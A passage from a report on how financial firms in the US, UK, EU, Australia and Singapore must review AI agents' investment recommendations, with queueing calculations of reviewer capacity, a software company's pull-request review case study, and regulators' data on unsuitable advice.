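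Firms must file some other texts with FINRA itself. If a retail communication compares one fund's performance with that of others, using a category that isn't generally published or that the fund company created, the firm must file it at least ten business days before using it. The firm must then withhold it until it has made any changes FINRA specifies. An agent can create such a ranking in seconds, and a reviewer who checks only the numbers may not realise that the firm must file it.

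In an answer posted in May 2024, FINRA told firms that chatbot messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A reply to one client's question is normally correspondence. If the chatbot gives the same promotional answer to 30 clients in a month, the firm may have published a retail communication that no principal approved. A firm can reduce that risk by having a principal approve a set of promotional answers and limiting the chatbot to them.

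At a minimum, Rule 3110 requires a principal to review incoming and outgoing correspondence well enough to identify complaints, client instructions, money or securities, and anything else that other rules require the firm to review. The record must identify the reviewer, the message and the date, and show what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Principals may delegate some of the work to unregistered staff but remain responsible for it.

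A firm that doesn't read all correspondence before sending it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that they comply. Because an agent cannot attend the training, this safeguard depends entirely, for the agent's messages, on the people who write its instructions and monitor its output.

### FINRA's proposal to make approval selective

FINRA may soon remove its requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes that each firm instead decide which kinds need this approval, in written procedures suited to its business. Firms that don't review everything in advance would have to train staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that the procedures work.

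The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, whether it recommends an investment, whether it appears tailored to an individual, and the firm's record of past problems. Several of these factors would make a mass mailing a strong candidate for prior approval if it recommends a complicated fund and an agent adapts it to each reader.

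FINRA gives AI as one of its reasons. The standard for an AI-generated message depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether it recommends or promotes something, and both are hard to track when a system writes many messages quickly. Firms and others also told FINRA that a fixed requirement for a principal's approval does not fit well with extensive use of AI to review communications. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

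According to the notice, between 2023 and 2025 FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use and found 10 percent of them noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before first use, 24 percent were noncompliant. A principal had to approve each communication before the firm could file it, so thousands of approved communications still broke the rules. The violations concerned fair and balanced presentation, which is a different problem from unsuitable recommendations.

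The same data offer some support for a selective approach. Firms in their first year produced 889, or about four-fifths, of the noncompliant texts filed before use, and 69 percent of all their filings failed. FINRA proposes to start the year of compulsory advance filing when a new firm first files something, because many firms now let months of that year pass before filing anything. It would also let firms file their own fund comparisons after use instead of before, because only about 13 percent of those failed.

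FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards would stay the same and firms would still be responsible for meeting them. This argument is reasonable about responsibility, but it doesn't show that selective review would catch as many bad texts. That would depend on how well each firm picks the risky texts for review.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and any change to the rule would need the SEC's approval. Until a new version takes effect, firms must keep approving retail communications under the existing rule. FINRA expressly allows firms to keep approving everything after that if they prefer. In the notice, FINRA also asks firms what makes it hard to supervise routine automatic messages such as balances, price alerts and trade confirmations.

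### What FINRA's guidance on agents adds

In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) discusses AI agents for the first time. It lists an agent's ability to act without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to have a "human in the loop". It also suggests that they consider monitoring which systems the agent can reach, tracking its actions and decisions, and restricting what it may do. For generative AI in general, FINRA says firms may want to check outputs regularly for errors and bias, and record which version of a model they used and when.

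None of this requires full review. The report creates no new legal requirements, and FINRA warns readers not to infer that firms must adopt the practices it describes. Ruppert attaches a similar disclaimer to his January 2026 post on agents, but he points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. A firm that relies on the freedom Rule 3110 gives it should take these differences seriously.

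FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, made the same legal point at a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance, saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). He advised firms to keep humans in the loop where appropriate and to have people accountable for the results. He expected this to become more important as agents become more autonomous.

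FINRA published its 2026 report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The 2027 edition does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. If FINRA keeps to last year's timetable, the new edition will come out in December, and a firm designing a review should check the passage on agents for changes.

### Investment advisers and the SEC's examiners

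The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs investment advisers in the United States, while brokers come under a different law. Advisers owe each client a fiduciary duty, which means they must give advice in the client's best interest and either avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. Advisers registered with the SEC must also have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

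These duties bind an adviser whether a person or an agent drafts the advice, but they include no general requirement that someone approve each recommendation. The rules can therefore differ between firms even when the same agent recommends the same annuity to the same client. A broker needs a principal's approval under Rule 2330, while a firm that is only an investment adviser has to satisfy its fiduciary duty but may decide how to check the recommendation. Many American firms are both brokers and investment advisers, and have to work out which role they are acting in.

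SEC examiners visit firms to check compliance, and they publish their priorities each year. The priorities for fiscal 2027 came out on 23 October 2026. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) explains that the SEC now uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, so a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss the relevant passages.

According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, examiners will assess whether algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles or stated strategies. Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) lists in more detail the factors examiners expect advisers to weigh, including time horizon, how easily the client can sell, and the cost of selling. An examiner who checked the savings client's file against that list would find the problem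 with the share fund, provided they opened the original meeting notes.

WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) reports that SEC examiners are also stepping up efforts to understand how generative AI in core business functions affects outcomes, and whether firms still meet obligations that apply regardless of technology. The priorities do not change those obligations, so a firm can't breach the priorities by reviewing only some of its agent's files.

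A firm can get into trouble by describing its review inaccurately. National Law Review reports that examiners will compare firms' operations and controls with what they tell investors about them. If an adviser's brochure promises that a qualified person reviews every recommendation, that has to be true, even though the law doesn't require the review. A firm that later moves to reading one file in five must also change its brochure. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading creates the same problem, although it is harder to detect.

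### Britain's pension transfer specialists

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to make sure that their personal recommendations are suitable. The main rules, in chapters 9 and 9A of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS), apply however the firm produces the advice. They also cover what the firm must find out about the client and, in many cases, the report it must provide. They don't require a second person to approve each recommendation, so most of an agent's work for British clients would fall in the group with no rule on individual review.

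COBS 19.1 requires, with narrow exceptions, that a pension transfer specialist either give or check advice about giving up guaranteed pension benefits. Typically, the member has a workplace pension that promises an income for life and could exchange it for a lump sum to invest elsewhere. The specialist is an individual who has passed the required exams and whom the firm has appointed to the role.

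A specialist who checks someone else's advice must review all of it, confirm that the recommendation suits the client, and agree to it in writing before the client receives it. An agent cannot qualify as a specialist, so a firm that lets an agent draft transfer advice needs a specialist to check every case. This is stricter than the American annuity rule, which requires the check only before the application leaves the firm. It therefore matches the strictest form of full review.

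If the guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000, the pension scheme's trustees must also check that the member has taken appropriate independent advice before they transfer the money. They confirm only that a suitably authorised adviser gave the advice, and do not judge whether it was right.

Beyond such cases, the Financial Conduct Authority has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are accountable for the parts of the business they run. A senior manager who uses an agent must take reasonable steps to control it, which could include full review or good testing with partial review.

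The Financial Conduct Authority opened the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, in January 2026 to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, including through agents that act with little human involvement. The review, dated July 2026, advises the regulator but doesn't change the handbook, so it neither allows a firm to drop a specialist's check nor requires a firm to approve every recommendation. Any new duty would have to come through rules or legislation. Targeted support, a newer British service that makes suggestions to groups of similar consumers, already has its own rules.

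### Europe's suitability rules and the AI Act

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires firms to collect information about a client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance of loss, and to recommend only what is suitable. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which sets out the details, a firm that gives advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment.

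A firm can give fully automated advice in Europe without a person approving each recommendation, but it cannot shift responsibility for an unsuitable recommendation to the agent or its supplier.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has published guidelines on how firms should meet the suitability requirement. Under these guidelines, firms that automate advice should document their tests of the algorithms, control changes to them, and have enough staff and technology to supervise them through an adequate and timely review of the advice. A firm should also be able to suspend the service if it finds an error that is likely to lead to unsuitable advice. The guidelines are not law, but national regulators have to declare whether they comply with them.

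ESMA's May 2024 public statement on AI in retail investment services applies the same thinking to newer systems. Management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and firms should test the tools thoroughly and check the quality of their input data. ESMA also warns that staff and clients may rely too much on AI, but it does not ask for a person to approve every recommendation.

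The EU's AI Act has few rules that apply to investment advice. Article 14, which requires human oversight, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and investment advice is not on the Annex III list of such systems. In finance, the list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for an individual's life or health insurance.

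An agent can still come under Article 14 because of its other functions. If it recommends a portfolio and also assesses whether the client can borrow against it, the credit assessment could make the system high-risk, even though the portfolio recommendation alone would not. Recommending a life insurance policy, however, does not in itself set the policy's price.

Even then, the Act wouldn't impose full review. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The article requires two people to verify each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features.

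An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An advice firm with a credit-scoring agent therefore has more than a year to prepare. The amendment did not delay the suitability rules under MiFID II, which already apply.

### Digital advice in Australia and Singapore

Australia's Corporations Act requires whoever gives a retail client personal financial advice to act in the client's best interests. When a computer program produces the advice, the Act treats the person who offers it through the program as the provider. A firm therefore owes this duty even when no human adviser took part, but it has no general duty to have an adviser approve each recommendation first.

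The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, in its guidance on digital advice (Regulatory Guide 255), expects a firm to have someone who understands the technology and algorithms and someone who can review the advice they produce. The firm should also test and monitor the advice regularly. A firm using an agent therefore can't rely only on engineers who don't know what suitable advice looks like, or only on advisers who don't know how the agent works.

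Singapore takes a similar approach. Its Financial Advisers Act requires a reasonable basis for a recommendation. In its 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services, the Monetary Authority of Singapore holds the board and senior management responsible for the algorithms and expects periodic checks on the quality of the advice. A firm can meet this expectation by testing samples.

In November 2025 the same authority consulted on separate guidelines for managing AI risk across the financial sector. The guidelines would cover agents and other kinds of AI, and firms would be expected to match their controls, including human oversight, to how much harm each use could do. An agent that chooses investments for retail clients would probably need closer oversight than one that summarises research for staff. Firms would still largely decide how to provide that oversight.

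### The duties by output and jurisdiction

The table lists binding rules first, then guidance. "None for each output" means the source contains no general duty for a person to approve or review each recommendation.

| Output | Jurisdiction | Approval or review duty | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended purchase or exchange of a deferred variable annuity | United States, brokers | Principal approves before the application goes to the insurer, within seven business days | FINRA Rule 2330 | Binding |
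| Recommendation or promotion sent to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | United States, brokers | Principal approves before use, with some exceptions | FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding; change proposed |
| Advice on giving up guaranteed pension benefits | United Kingdom | Pension transfer specialist gives the advice, or checks it before the client receives it | COBS 19.1 | Binding |
| Securities transactions | United States, brokers | Principal reviews; the firm may use a risk-based system | FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding |
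| Letters and chatbot messages to 25 or fewer retail investors in 30 days | United States, brokers | Principal supervises; the firm decides by risk what to read before use | FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding |
| Recommendations by investment advisers | United States | None for each output; fiduciary duty and compliance policies apply | Investment Advisers Act and SEC rules | Binding |
| Other personal recommendations | United Kingdom | None for each output; advice must be suitable | COBS 9 and 9A | Binding |
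| Investment advice | European Union | None for each output; the firm stays responsible for suitability | MiFID II and Delegated Regulation 2017/565 | Binding |
| Credit scoring of individuals, and pricing of their life or health insurance | European Union | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system, from 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, not yet applicable |
| Personal advice from a computer program | Australia | None for each output; best interests duty applies | Corporations Act | Binding |
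| Recommendations from a digital adviser | Singapore | None for each output; recommendations need a reasonable basis | Financial Advisers Act | Binding |
| Actions and outputs of AI agents | United States, brokers | Consider where to put a human in the loop | FINRA 2026 oversight report | Guidance |
| Automated investment advice | European Union | Adequate and timely review of the advice | ESMA suitability guidelines | Guidance |
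| Digital advice | Australia | Staff able to review the advice; regular monitoring and testing | Regulatory Guide 255 | Guidance |
| Digital advice | Singapore | Periodic checks on the quality of the advice | 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services | Guidance |

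## What reviewing everything does to throughput

Under full review, the number of clients a firm can serve depends on its reviewers' time, however fast the agent drafts. In the invented firm, a reviewer who spends 6 hours a day on review and 20 minutes on each file can read 18 files a day. Twenty reviewers can therefore read 360:

capacity = reviewers × review hours per day ÷ hours per file = 20 × 6 ÷ ⅓ = 360 reviews a day

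Utilisation is the number of reviews required each day divided by daily review capacity. The agent's 300 drafts take up 83 percent of the 360 reviews available, which looks comfortable.

That figure counts each draft only once. The reviewers return 45 of the 300, or 15 percent, and somebody has to approve the corrected versions too. Suppose a corrected draft is no more likely to pass than a new one. Of the 45 resubmitted files, reviewers then return about 7, of those 7 they return 1, and so on:

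reviews needed = 300 + 45 + 6.75 + 1.01 + … = 300 ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 353 a day

Utilisation is 98 percent if corrected drafts fail review as often as first drafts. That assumption is rather pessimistic, because a reviewer who explains clearly what was wrong should usually get a better file back. But even if every corrected draft passed, the firm would need 345 reviews a day, or 96 percent of its capacity.

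Most of the extra work comes from returning sound drafts. If the reviewers returned only the 9 unsuitable drafts they catch, the same calculation would give about 309 reviews a day. Returning sound drafts therefore takes the time of more than two reviewers.

The firm has 353 reviews to do each day and capacity for 360. When one reviewer is ill, capacity drops to 342 and the queue grows by about 11 reviews a day until she comes back.

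### Why files wait even when there is spare capacity

If files arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 20 minutes, no file would wait, even at 98 percent. In practice, several files may arrive within a minute and then none for the next ten. Reviewers cannot save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next rush. With little spare capacity, they take a long time to clear a rush, and another is likely to arrive before they finish.

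Little's law relates the length of a queue to the time files spend in it:

average number of files waiting = files arriving per hour × average wait in hours

Little's law holds for almost any queue that is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run, whatever the pattern of arrivals. A manager can use it to estimate the average wait without timing individual files. If 353 files join the queue in a 6-hour day and 45 are waiting on average, the average wait is 45 ÷ 353 of that 6-hour day, or about 46 minutes.

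Little's law does not show how hiring or losing a reviewer would change the wait. Planners often estimate this with Erlang C, a formula for a single queue served by several people, which call centres use to set staffing levels. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on controlling AI agents, applies the formula to the staff who rule on actions that agents refer to them.

The formula needs the number of reviewers, *c*, and the number that the incoming work would keep constantly busy, *a*. Each reviewer can do 18 reviews a day, so 300 reviews give *a* = 16.7 and 353 give *a* = 19.6. The chance that a file has to wait at all is

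P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the average wait is

W = P × review time ÷ (c − a)

With 300 reviews a day, P is 0.34 and the average wait is 0.34 × 20 ÷ 3.33, or about 2 minutes. With 353, P is 0.90 and the average wait is 0.90 × 20 ÷ 0.39, or about 46 minutes. Most of the increase comes from the fall in the divisor, *c* − *a*, from 3.33 to 0.39. The divisor is the number of reviewers the firm has beyond what the work needs. At full utilisation it would be zero, and the formula would no longer give a finite wait.

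| Reviews a day | Utilisation | Average wait for one reading | Files waiting on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 324 | 90% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 342 | 95% | 15 minutes | 14 |
| 353 | 98% | 46 minutes | 45 |

These are minutes of working time, so a file that arrives late in the day may wait until the next morning. The averages also include some long waits. At 98 percent, one file in ten waits nearly two hours for a single reading, and a returned file has to queue again.

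Near full utilisation, a small change in staffing has a large effect on waiting times. At 353 reviews a day, hiring one more reviewer would cut the average wait from 46 minutes to about 10, and hiring a second would cut it to about 4. A firm that plans for 100 percent utilisation to avoid idle reviewers will save one or two salaries but will always have a queue.

### What the formula assumes

Erlang C assumes that files arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that all files join one queue, that any free reviewer can take the next file, and that nobody withdraws a file because it has waited too long. It treats review times as exponentially distributed, with most reviews short and a few very long. The formula gives a long-run average. At 98 percent utilisation, the invented firm's queue would take weeks to settle around that average, so one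 good week is weak evidence of how long files will wait in the long run.

The assumption about arrivals is the easiest to break with an AI agent, because an agent can work through the night. Suppose it delivers all 300 drafts at nine in the morning. Even if every review took exactly 20 minutes and no file came back, the average wait would be 140 minutes, compared with 2 minutes in the table. Utilisation would still be 83 percent, because the total work is the same. For most clients, it makes no difference whether a draft waits in the agent's output or in the reviewers' queue, but a firm that measures its review by waiting time should know which of these waits it is counting.

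Assuming one shared queue also understates waiting times at a firm whose reviewers specialise. If only three of the twenty reviewers may approve annuities, annuity files can wait for hours while the others sit idle.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, studied what happens when review times vary more or less than Erlang C assumes. They treat the whole team as a single server, and in their formula the average wait is proportional to (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its average. The exponential distribution used in Erlang C has *v* = 1. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, *v* would be 0 and the wait would halve. If nine files in ten took 10 minutes and the tenth took 110, the average would still be 20 minutes, but *v* would be 2.25. The 46-minute wait would then grow to roughly 75 minutes, if the same factor holds approximately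 for 20 reviewers.

Errors that slip through review can produce this kind of pattern, because fixing them later takes far longer than an ordinary review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer needs only half an hour, but 15 percent of the drafts contain errors that she misses and that take a long time to fix later. Using AI cuts the average time per task to 0.85 hours, but tasks still wait longer unless there is so much work that doing it by hand would fill more than about 76 percent of the team's time. These figures come from a model rather than from measurements, but the example shows why a firm cannot judge its review by average time per file alone.

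The invented firm has little time for such repairs. At 353 reviews a day, its reviewers have about 2.4 hours left between them, and spending 24 minutes on each of the day's 6 escaped errors would use all of it. A complaint from the savings client would take much longer. In practice, many errors surface years later or never, and a complaints team would handle some of the rest, so the review queue may look manageable long after clients have been harmed.

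### How much more advice a firm can produce

If a piece of advice used to take five hours of human work and now takes a 20-minute review, the firm can produce at most fifteen times as much per human hour. A faster agent would not change this, because the agent's own time is not part of the calculation:

ceiling on the gain = human time per recommendation before ÷ human time per recommendation after = 300 ÷ 20 = 15

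Few firms will get close to the ceiling of 15 approved recommendations. With 15 percent of files returned, review takes an average of 23.5 minutes per approved recommendation, which lowers the ceiling to about 13. If a human adviser also spends half an hour correcting each returned file, the ceiling falls to about 10.

The work that the agent never took over matters more. Suppose one of the original five hours was a client meeting that the firm still wants a person to hold. Each recommendation then takes at least 80 minutes of human time, which limits the firm to 3.75 times its original output. Halving the review to 10 minutes would raise that limit only to about 4.3 times. A firm that hopes to multiply its output by cutting review time should first check whether review takes up most of its people's time.

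Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions for AI to help an overloaded team keep up with its work. Review plus the expected repair work must take less human time than doing the task by hand, and the AI must handle a large enough share of the tasks. Suppose 60 clients a day ask the invented firm for advice, and its 20 reviewers are also qualified to write it. Doing all the work by hand would take 300 hours a day, and they have 120. Each case the agent drafts saves about 4.6 hours, after allowing for returns, so it must draft at least 40 of the 60 to stop the queue from growing. A pilot that gave the agent only 10 simple cases a day could save time on each one without shortening clients' waits.

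### When the agent drafts twice as much

A firm may be able to double its agent's output just by changing settings, but doubling the number of qualified reviewers takes much longer. A firm under pressure to show results from its agent may increase output without adding enough reviewers to check it.

At 600 drafts a day, the invented firm's reviewers can still do only 360 reviews. They approve about 306 files and return the other 54. The backlog of unapproved recommendations therefore grows by about 294 a day, or 1,470 in a five-day week. Erlang C cannot estimate the wait because the queue never reaches a steady state. Each day adds about four-fifths of a working day to a new file's wait for its first review.

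Within two working weeks, that wait would exceed seven working days, FINRA's limit for a principal to decide on a variable annuity. The firm could stay within the rule by reviewing annuities first, but this would add no capacity, so every other client would wait longer.

To keep up with 600 drafts a day, the firm needs 600 ÷ 0.85, or about 706 reviews a day, which takes at least 40 reviewers. With exactly 40, utilisation would again be 98 percent, but the average wait would be about 22 minutes instead of 46, because a large team absorbs random rushes better than a small one. This is one of the few ways full review gets easier as a firm grows, but the number of reviewers still has to rise almost in line with the number of drafts.

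A firm that cannot hire can slow the agent down. Drafts that nobody has time to approve don't help clients, and they go out of date while they wait. The invented firm could limit its agent to 290 drafts a day, which would need about 341 reviews. It would give up 10 recommendations a day, but the average wait would fall by two-thirds, to roughly 15 minutes.

### Halving the review time

The cheapest way to double review capacity is to halve the time spent on each review. If the invented firm cut its target from 20 minutes to 10, its 20 reviewers could do 720 reviews a day, enough to cover 600 drafts without hiring anyone.

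Of 600 drafts a day, 30 are unsuitable. If we assume that faster reading lowers the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, the number of unsuitable drafts reaching clients would rise from 12 to 18 a day. A later section explains why hurried reviewers miss more.

| | 300 drafts, 20 minutes | 600 drafts, 20 minutes | 600 drafts, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
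| Escaped errors a day | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Escaped errors in 250 working days | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

When the number of drafts doubles, the number of errors that reviewers miss triples. If reviewers keep returning the same share of suitable drafts, the unsuitable share of approved recommendations rises from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. The firm's own records contain only returns and approvals, so a manager would see twice as many clients served by the same staff but neither of these increases in error.

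Avoiding the extra 6 errors a day would take 20 more reviewers working a total of 120 hours, or 20 hours per error. At an assumed cost of $60 an hour, the firm would pay $1,200 to stop one unsuitable recommendation. If the savings client's share fund fell by a fifth before she needed her $40,000, she would lose $8,000 on that half of her money alone. Many unsuitable recommendations do far less harm than that, so the extra reviewers are worth their cost only if the average error is fairly serious. The calculation leaves out the cost of complaints and of any action by the regulator.

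Nobody has to order reviewers to hurry for this to happen. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer glances at each draft, judges how risky it looks, and checks it properly only if the risk exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of delaying the other tasks ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

When the queue is longer, each extra minute of review delays more people, so the threshold is higher. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. The reviewer then approves drafts that she thinks have up to a one-in-three chance of containing an error. In this model, she does so because it minimises the combined harm from delays and errors as she sees it, not because she is lazy or careless.

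Under full review, she would have to approve those drafts formally, so the firm's records would still show that a person had reviewed every file. A firm can guard against this by setting a minimum time or a fixed list of checks for each file, but it then has to accept the resulting queue.

### What happened at a software company

Software companies met this problem earlier than advice firms, because AI agents write a lot of code and colleagues normally review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

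The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The reviewers kept up without reading everything. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. These figures fit well with the explanation that reviewers stopped checking, but they do not prove it, because an approval without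 comment may follow a careful reading.

Waiting times partly followed the pattern that queueing theory predicts. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company letting more work bypass human review, since reviewers had not become any faster.

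They also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion. A queueing formula would leave out most of this extra time, because it arose after a reviewer had started. An advice firm could make the same mistake by assuming that AI-written files take 20 minutes to review because human advisers' files do. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the company itself decided which pull requests to label as AI-written.

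The study's findings on quality are more reassuring. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they did not do disproportionately more fixing after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects.

### What does not carry over from software

The company could let code skip human review when the queue grew too long. An advice firm that did the same would no longer have full review, and for annuities and guaranteed pensions it would break the law. A firm that keeps full review can only let files wait or let reviewers read less carefully, which is harder to notice than a delay.

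Mistakes in code also tend to surface sooner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software as an exception among the uses of agents, because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly, whereas legal work has to be checked by a qualified practitioner. Investment advice is closer to law. No automated test will catch an agent recommending a share fund to a woman who needs her money in eighteen months. The flat quality figures at the software company are therefore weak evidence that an advice firm could halve its scrutiny without harm.

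The reviewers also differ. Developers review each other's code, so anyone who writes more code can also be asked to review more. An advice firm's reviewers need particular qualifications, and the agent that writes the drafts cannot help review them. The software company was also keen to use AI tools and set no limit on spending on them, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the gains, not as typical of the industry.

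A company set a target for output, output rose faster than the number of reviewers, and the records tracking the target showed success. The same basic sequence still seems likely to recur in financial advice. The invented firm, for example, could go through it with a target for approved recommendations.

### A supplier's figures from regulated finance

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports on a company closer to the advice business, Zafin, which makes pricing software for banks. Zafin used its own AI platform on 49 real requests for new features, and a person could review the request, the plan and the result. The authors work for Zafin, so they have an interest in a good result.

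The developers estimated that the platform saved 53 percent of the effort on average. They put the saving at 38 percent on a complex program that applies banks' pricing rules, and 76 percent on a simpler one that bankers use to negotiate deals. Savings of this size would let the same staff produce roughly 1.6 to 4 times as much, far below the theoretical ceiling of 15 times. The top of that range is close to the 3.75 times that applies when an hour of human work remains.

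People still had to step in an average of 2.9 times per request to steer the agent, answer its questions or correct it. In the invented firm, a file needs about 1.2 readings before approval. If each file instead needed 2.9 interventions of 20 minutes, the firm could complete only about 124 recommendations a day, though an intervention may take much less time than a full review.

These results are weak evidence. The developers estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, their team leaders checked the estimates, and there was no comparison group. Nobody measured code quality, so the study can't show what the reviews achieved. Daya and colleagues describe their results as descriptive and do not claim cause and effect. Although human control is the supplier's main selling point, they also expect that reviewing every item will become impractical as volume grows. They recommend regularly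 re-running past cases to keep oversight defensible after that.

Both studies are about code, and neither gives an advice firm a figure it could use for its own review time. A firm can best estimate that by timing its own reviewers for a few weeks, recording simple and complicated files separately.

### What delay costs the client

A wait of 46 minutes, or even a day, costs most clients very little. If the savings client's $80,000 should be in investments that grow 5 percent a year, each working day of delay costs her about $16 on average. Prices may move 1 percent in a day, which would be $800 for her, but they are about as likely to fall before she buys as to rise.

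Review delays matter more for time-sensitive trading ideas and for clients who already hold something unsuitable. For example, a client with all her savings in one company's shares remains fully exposed to that company while the advice to sell waits for review.

A long backlog creates extra work. Fees, interest rates and the client's plans can change within a month, so a reviewer who opens a four-week-old file must check whether its facts still hold. Some drafts that were sound when the agent wrote them will be out of date, so the agent must redo them and they go back into the queue.

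Besanson proposes that when an agent refers an action to a person, the system should refuse the action if nobody can rule on it while it can still be undone. In his example, an agent that buys supplies needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the system cancels the order if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. The invented firm could not use such a short limit, because about 6 percent of its files wait longer than ten minutes at 83 percent utilisation, and about three-quarters do at 98 percent.

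Refusing by default can leave a client who needs financial advice with no help at all, although it is sensible for a purchase order or a risky trade. A firm that stops taking new clients because its reviewers are busy can also leave people without help, and its error figures do not include them.

In the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 Financial Lives survey, only about 9 percent of British adults had taken regulated financial advice in the previous year. Many of the others did not need or want it, so the figure does not measure unmet demand. But it does suggest that there is room for cheaper advice, and that when a firm's capacity is limited, people who are not its clients lose out.

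The best argument for faster review is that the invented firm could serve 300 more people a day by halving its review time. About 96 percent of the recommendations it approved would be suitable, which may be good odds for someone who would otherwise leave her savings in a poor account for twenty years. But a person who gets no advice may be cautious, while one who receives a confidently worded, reviewer-approved letter may put everything she has into the wrong fund. The firm also owes a duty of suitability only to the clients it advises, not to the people it turns away. Serving more people does not excuse the 18 unsuitable recommendations a day, and the firm would have to defend each of them on its own facts.

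## How many bad recommendations review has caught in financial advice

To measure a catch rate, an assessor has to judge every draft independently of the reviewers, including the drafts they returned, and there have to be enough unsuitable drafts for a precise estimate. The invented firm has 15 unsuitable drafts a day. If its reviewers return 9 of them one day, their long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. If they returned the same share of 100 unsuitable drafts, the range would narrow to roughly 50 to 70 percent. Only one draft in twenty is unsuitable, so the assessor would have to read about 2,000 drafts to find 100 unsuitable ones.

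Regulators in Britain, the United States and Australia have published large reviews of advice that a second person had checked or should have checked. The assessors were independent of the firms but mostly saw only advice that had reached clients, so the catch rate can't be calculated from the errors they found. Suppose three firms each let 6 unsuitable recommendations through a day. Advisers at the first firm drafted 60 unsuitable recommendations and reviewers caught 54, a catch rate of 90 percent. At the second, reviewers caught 9 of 15, or 60 percent. At the third, they caught none of 6. A regulator who read only the approved files would find the same number of errors at all three firms.

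Human advisers were responsible for the advice in these reviews. Other studies test language models as financial advisers, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested how professionals oversee AI advice in lending and hiring. None of this work measures what share of an AI agent's bad recommendations full review catches.

### British pension transfers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thinks that most people should keep a guaranteed pension. Its assessors have judged several samples of the advice that a pension transfer specialist must give or check. In most of the files, the adviser had recommended leaving the pension. The assessors follow a written method, the FCA's *Instructions for Defined Benefit*, and *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020) gives the results.

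| Files | Suitable | Unsuitable | Too little information to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two phases, 88 files | 47% | 17% | 36% |
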